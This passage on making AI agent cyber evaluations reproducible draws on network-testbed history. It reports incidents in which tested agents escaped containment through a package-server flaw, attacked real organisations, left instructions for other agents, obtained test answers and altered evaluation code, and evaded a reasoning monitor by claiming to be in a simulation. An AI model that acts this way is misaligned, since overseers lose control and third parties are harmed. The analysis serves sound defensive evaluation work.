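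Problems with the tasks can be just as important. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Opus could not have originally scored 87.1% if every broken task counted as a failure, so faulty tasks don't simply lower everyone's score by the same amount.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 67% to 71%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

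Researchers could find these effects because coding tests are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, but intrusion tests are much more expensive. With ten runs under each condition, even a change from 3 successes to 6 could easily be due to chance, so the environment could affect results much more on an AI test network than on Terminal-Bench without anyone detecting it from the scores.

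## Which testbed lessons apply to AI agents, and where the comparison fails

An AI test network uses much the same infrastructure as Emulab or DETERLab, including virtual hosts, emulated links, stored disk images and barriers that isolate the network. This infrastructure can fail in the same ways whatever program runs on it, so the lessons about catching its failures also apply well to AI agents. The comparison is weaker where testbed operators could rely on the program under test to behave much the same in every run, and it fails where the program can study its surroundings and act on what it finds.

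### Checking every run for failed hosts

An emulated network can go wrong without producing an error message, so Emulab rejected experiments it couldn't run properly, and Mininet-HiFi checks packet timing during each run. The following numbers are only an illustration of how such a failure could affect an AI agent's score.

Suppose a test network has ten hosts, and each fails silently in 1% of runs, independently of the others. All ten work in 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4% of runs. If an agent can't succeed when any host has failed, a true success rate of 60% will show up as 0.904 × 60% ≈ 54%.

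Repeating the test a few times wouldn't expose the fault. Six successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%, which covers both figures. Testers would need nearly 1,200 runs on the faulty network and as many on a perfect one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those runs would cost about $390,000 at $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. A script that checks each host's services throughout the run could detect a host failure the first time it happened. The script should also record processor, memory and disk use, to catch hosts that are overloaded but still running.

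The example is rather pessimistic, since an agent may not need every host. If its route uses four of the ten, the measured rate falls only to 58%. But the fault also distorts comparisons between models. It lowers the measured success rate by 8.6 points for a model that succeeds 90% of the time and by only about 1 point for one that succeeds 10% of the time, so the two look closer than they are.

Parts of a test setup can fail unnoticed. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes tests of automated defenders against an automated attacker called Lore. One host had no monitoring software for the entire evaluation, so the defenders couldn't see any activity on it. At another point Lore performed badly, and the researchers assumed the defenders were blocking it. They discovered the problem only when they tried a defender that did nothing,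 which scored very well because Lore was also doing nothing. A do-nothing agent is a simple control that any tester could add.

Testers also have to decide in advance what to do with a faulty run. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports that a connection error ended 30 episodes in its first run, and they were counted as failures. The researchers now repeat such episodes instead of counting them. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated workplace, voids any run in which the scripted events didn't happen as written.

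An agent that attacks a network can also break it, which complicates this rule. If testers repeat every run in which a server crashed, an agent that crashes servers gets extra attempts. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer infrastructure, repeats a run without penalty only if the setup fails before the agent starts. After that, any damage the agent does counts against it. This stops agents from gaining attempts by crashing servers, but a tester who used the same policy without a health log would also blame the agent for a server that crashed by itself. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports scores both with and without repeated runs, so readers can see how much the repeats change the results.

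Successful runs need the same checks as failed ones. The router mistake in Zero Energy helped the agents, and a tester who investigated only failures might never have found it.

### Publishing the default settings

Chertov and colleagues traced large differences between testbeds to buffer sizes missing from the experiment files. A test of an AI agent has even more such settings, including the exact instructions, the available tools and the limits on time and memory. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began their audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, out of frustration that two papers could report different scores for the same model on the same test and readers could not tell why.

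*RangeFactory* (2026), which presents a system for generating AI test networks, describes its test settings in useful detail. Each model had one run per condition, with at most 300 turns and one hour. Three models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's choice of words least random, but Kimi K3 ran at 1, the lowest its provider allowed. The other sampling settings were mostly the providers' defaults, which makes the tests harder to reproduce because a provider can change its defaults without the tester knowing.

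Simulated users have settings too. In the tests against Lore, they could at first switch machines on, as real employees can, and they became one of the biggest threats to the network's security. The researchers then removed this ability. Anyone comparing two results from such a network would need to know whether the simulated users could switch machines on.

A settings file can't control every test condition. Anthropic points out that a model's developer can reserve hardware for its tests, while outside testers have to put up with slow responses at busy times. It recommends running public coding tests at several times of day and on several days to average out these differences. That may be impractical on a network where each run takes 15 hours, but testers could at least publish the start times.

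### Defining the starting state

Emulab's users couldn't always tell whether a new run started from a clean state. Testers of AI agents have to reset both the network and the agent. *RangeFactory* clears the agent's context (everything it has read and written), and *InfraBench* builds a new environment for every attempt.

Testers should confirm that the reset worked by comparing accounts, running services and important files with a stored list. They should also list scheduled events. In the tests against Lore, the machine running the defenders restarted every midnight, so a 15-hour run started at a random time had a better than even chance of including a restart. The network also generated security events even when no agent was present.

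A disk image can't reset anything outside the testbed network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test with open Internet access in which one agent left accounts and files on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, with instructions for other agents. Later agents found and used them, so their runs were not independent. A confidence interval that treats the runs as independent could be badly misleading.

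### Recording what the agent did

The Emulab workbench depended on people remembering to record their work. An AI agent's work is much easier to record because its commands already pass through software that can log them. The lesson about recording work may therefore suit AI tests better than the testbed experiments it came from.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail result alone can hide what happened. When they studied the logs of a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the test understate by nearly half how often leading agents could succeed five times in a row. They also cite tests in which mistakes in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Reading logs costs far less than running more tests,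 but it still takes someone's time.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how useful old logs can be. Anthropic searched 141,006 stored runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reported that the search had missed a set of runs, one of which contained a fourth case from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used a model to review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

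The agent's own account isn't enough, because it can be wrong about the network. In the case that worried Anthropic most, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that a monitor reading this reasoning would have accepted the claim and missed the attack. Testers therefore need separate logs from the network, like those that DETER's intrusion detection system produced.

### Comparing part of the network with real equipment

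White and colleagues ran a game both in emulation and on the live Internet, and Chertov and colleagues compared PC routers with commercial ones. Testers of AI agents could make similar comparisons for a few important hosts.

Zero Energy would be a good place to start, because AISI had to turn off a Windows password protection there. AISI could set up two or three physical computers with the protection on and repeat the commands from a successful run. If a command that obtained a password in the emulated network failed on a physical computer, the agent's success depended on the missing protection. This test wouldn't give a corrected score, because the agent might have found another way in, but it would show which steps to doubt.

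Testing on a complete real network is much harder. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested agents on an organisation's live network and had human professionals attack it as well. The organisation's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have stopped. As PlanetLab's operators found, using a real network doesn't guarantee realistic conditions. The study also had too few participants for a reliable statistical comparison, and no one can restore a working organisation's network to its original state for a second team.

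### When packet timing still matters

Most of the work on delay nodes and virtual clocks matters much less for testing AI agents. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers group the steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones and score an agent by how far it gets. A stolen password works just as well if the reply takes 21 milliseconds instead of 20. The extra 1.2 milliseconds that Emulab's delay node added to each round trip would add only 12 seconds to an agent's run over 10,000 round trips.

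Larger delays can still change the result in a few situations:

- **Timeouts.** A scanning tool may report that a slow host doesn't exist, and the agent may never try it again.
- **Time limits.** The *RangeFactory* limits allow an average of 12 seconds per turn. If overloaded machines add 2 seconds to each of 300 turns, the agent loses ten minutes of its hour. The effect could be greater in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), where two teams of agents attacked each other's machines for 15 minutes. A delay on one side would help the other.
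- **Detection.** Some defences raise an alarm after a certain number of failed logins per minute. A slow link spreads the attempts out, so the same attack may go unnoticed.

Testers can check whether timing matters without running the agent again. They can replay the commands from a successful run at the normal delay, twice the delay and ten times the delay, and record which commands fail and which alarms go off. The replay doesn't use a model, so it takes little compute and removes the agent's randomness. If the outcome changes, they should run the agent at both the normal delay and a delay that changed the outcome, in random order, because the replay can't show how the agent would have responded to a failed command.

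### An agent that changes its behaviour

A researcher who reran the denial-of-service experiment could send the same pulses of traffic each time, but an agent may choose a different route into the network on every run, and testers can't always make it repeat its choices. *RangeFactory* notes that the model providers offered no common way to fix the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Bjarnason and colleagues found considerable variation in coding scores even with random sampling turned off. A second team can therefore hope to match the spread of results over many runs, but not the steps of any one run.

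One of Anthropic's cases shows how misleading a single run can be. A research model attacked a real system, realised that the system was real and stopped. Anthropic's first report treated this as somewhat encouraging. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the transcript, somewhat as Burtsev and colleagues had hoped to restart whole experiments. In most of these continuations, the model carried on with the attack.

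Agents can also respond to faults in the test. If a server is missing, an ordinary program usually stops or waits, and the researcher sees a poor result. In two of Anthropic's cases, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target and started looking for other ways to complete the task. One model scanned about 9,000 other targets. A network fault can therefore change what the test measures, and a missing server can also become a safety problem if the network's barriers are weak.

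### Keeping agents inside the test network

In July and August 2026, three organisations reported that agents had reached outside systems during security tests. The case OpenAI (2026) reported was the most technically demanding because the agents had no direct Internet access.

| Tester | Planned Internet access | How the agents reached outside systems | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
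| AISI | Open | They used the access AISI had provided | Security staff noticed unusual outgoing data |
| Anthropic | None | A partner's environment had been connected by mistake | A search of stored runs |
| OpenAI | Software packages only, through an internal server | They exploited an unknown flaw in that server | Security staff noticed unusual activity |

In AISI's test, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to their test and obtained them from systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. All three organisations had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so these figures don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

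DETER's precautions would have helped in some of these cases. Its firewalls guarded against a cable in the wrong port, a mistake much like the one in Anthropic's tests. As part of the health check before each run, testers should also try to reach an outside address from every host and refuse to start if any attempt succeeds. Anthropic told the models that they had no Internet access, but apparently nobody had checked every path.

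OpenAI's case is harder to prevent with DETER's methods. Wroclawski and colleagues wanted a kind of promise from researchers that nobody can make about an agent able to find new flaws in the barriers. The way out was a package server provided for convenience. SPHERE's usual level of access also lets experiments download software, which is reasonable for most research but risky when testing a capable attacking agent. Testers could copy in the necessary software beforehand and then close the connection.

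The tasks may also have encouraged the agents to look outside. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions acted the same way. It is still adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These checks won't work for a network like Zero Energy, whose designers didn't plan a route.

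### Clues that reveal or distort the test

Accidental clues like the time-to-live values in the Lincoln Laboratory evaluations can also help AI agents, which can actively search for them. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found the answers to security challenges on blogs, exploited errors in scoring programs, or changed the evaluation code to report success.

An agent can also work out that it is in a test. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat. In early experiments, they recognised the simulation from signs such as the names of its sensors and the way its clock behaved. The researchers then gave the sensors realistic names and made simulated time advance slightly with every command. Across 672 later episodes, only three reports used the word "simulation" or a related word, and none claimed that the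 habitat was simulated. The researchers acknowledge that this change in what agents wrote doesn't prove that they believed the habitat was real.

AI agents pose a new problem for testbed techniques that stop or slow the hosts' clocks, because an agent that can compare those clocks with any outside source might notice the discrepancy immediately.

Agents can also mistake the real world for a test. In Anthropic's most serious case, the model treated genuine security certificates and the date, 2026, as signs of a simulation. Anthropic at first reported that the models had believed they were in a simulation, but later said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what they wrote. Its reason was that clearer evidence that the Internet was real made this model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

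*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) looked for similar reasoning in simulated versions of AISI's test. Most of the models considered whether Internet services were simulated, and did so in more than half of the samples. All the services were simulated, but every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that they were real than that they were simulated. An agent's conclusions are therefore not a reliable guide to what the network looks like.

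Recognizing a testbed may affect an agent's score on a test of ability mainly because an agent that expects a puzzle can assume it has a solution. The agent then treats a file of passwords on a shared drive as a deliberate hint and keeps going where a real attacker might give up. If the test measures whether the agent respects limits, recognizing the testbed could ruin the result.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to check whether the test environment is what lets an agent recognise a test. The testers took tasks from real use and ran them in a test environment. If an agent is more likely to recognise the test there than in the original setting, the cause is the environment, because the task is the same. Testers could do this with an AI test network by giving the agent the same small task on emulated and physical hosts.

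### Models that later disappear

Testers usually can't keep an old model the way Emulab kept its old PCs, because the model runs on its developer's computers. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved in its July incident and restricted researchers' access to it. Outsiders couldn't have repeated the test even without these restrictions, because OpenAI had never planned to release the model. When a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can use an artifact that depends on it, whereas some artifacts in the 2026 reuse study were unusable only for researchers who lacked special hardware or software.

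Leon and Niroula, at New York University, built OpenMCP, a test of how well agents carry out ordinary computer tasks, such as creating a note or changing a program's settings. They noticed that most similar tests relied on commercial models, which can change or disappear without warning, so they ran models on machines they controlled in the Chameleon testbed. They published the whole setup there for others to copy.

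This doesn't help testers judge how dangerous a company's newest model is, but they could still run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, on the same network. If the same copy of that model succeeds in 5 of 10 runs one year and 0 of 10 the next, something in the test has probably changed. Ten runs would miss smaller changes, and the comparison requires a model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. USENIX (2024) published plans for SPHERE that included only about ten servers with the graphics processors such models need.

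### Open networks and private ones

Mahoney and Chan could find the flaw in the Lincoln Laboratory evaluations because the data were public. Publishing a description of an AI test network and its solution carries an extra risk, since it can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then reproduce the route from its training data instead of working it out, which would raise its score even if it were no more skilled.

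Several groups favour open or shared tests. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) makes all its scripts, data and configurations public so that others can reproduce its results. Mirkovic and Balenson argue that private data and custom-built testbeds make security research hard to reproduce and compare. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports Atir's policy argument that realistic tests of AI agents need sustained national investment and facilities that several institutions can share.

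AISI keeps its best-known networks private, and evidence from coding tests supports some caution. Cursor cited earlier research showing that answers to these tests had leaked into public sources. Blocking the Internet during a run prevents an agent from looking up the answers, but it can still use any it learned in training.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes that AISI missed. They learned about the Zero Energy router mistake because AISI disclosed it. A single private network also becomes less useful as testers learn its quirks and adjust their agents to them.

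Generating many networks can give testers some of both benefits. They could publish the program that builds the networks, the default settings, the health checks and a few complete examples, then use unpublished networks for the actual scores. The networks would have to differ in more than names, addresses and passwords, because a model could still remember the order of the attack steps. *RangeFactory* treats four versions of the same attack as matched observations, not as four independent attacks. Once a network is too easy to be useful, testers could release it for others to inspect. They could then use an open-weight model that predates the release as a control. If newer models' scores rise much more on the published network than on comparable private ones, while the old model does equally well on both, contamination is a likely explanation.

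A shared testbed could also let outsiders examine a private network without receiving a copy of it. There is some precedent for this. Mirkovic and Balenson list several DARPA programmes that used DETERLab for testing and evaluation, including one on defences against denial-of-service attacks. SPHERE offers full isolation for risky experiments and supports security exercises for students, but their 2026 poster and presentation don't mention testing AI agents. OpenMCP on Chameleon is closer because it involves agents, but they organise notes and edit files rather than attack networks.

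Testing attacking agents on a public testbed would require much stricter rules. An agent that escaped its own network might reach other researchers' experiments on the same facility before it reached the Internet. The operators would probably have to reserve separate machines and turn off remote access during the run, as DETER could do for its most dangerous experiments. The model would also need to run inside the isolated network, since a connection to a company's servers is another possible way out. That would be practical with an open-weight model, but testing a company's newest model would require the company to trust the testbed with a copy.
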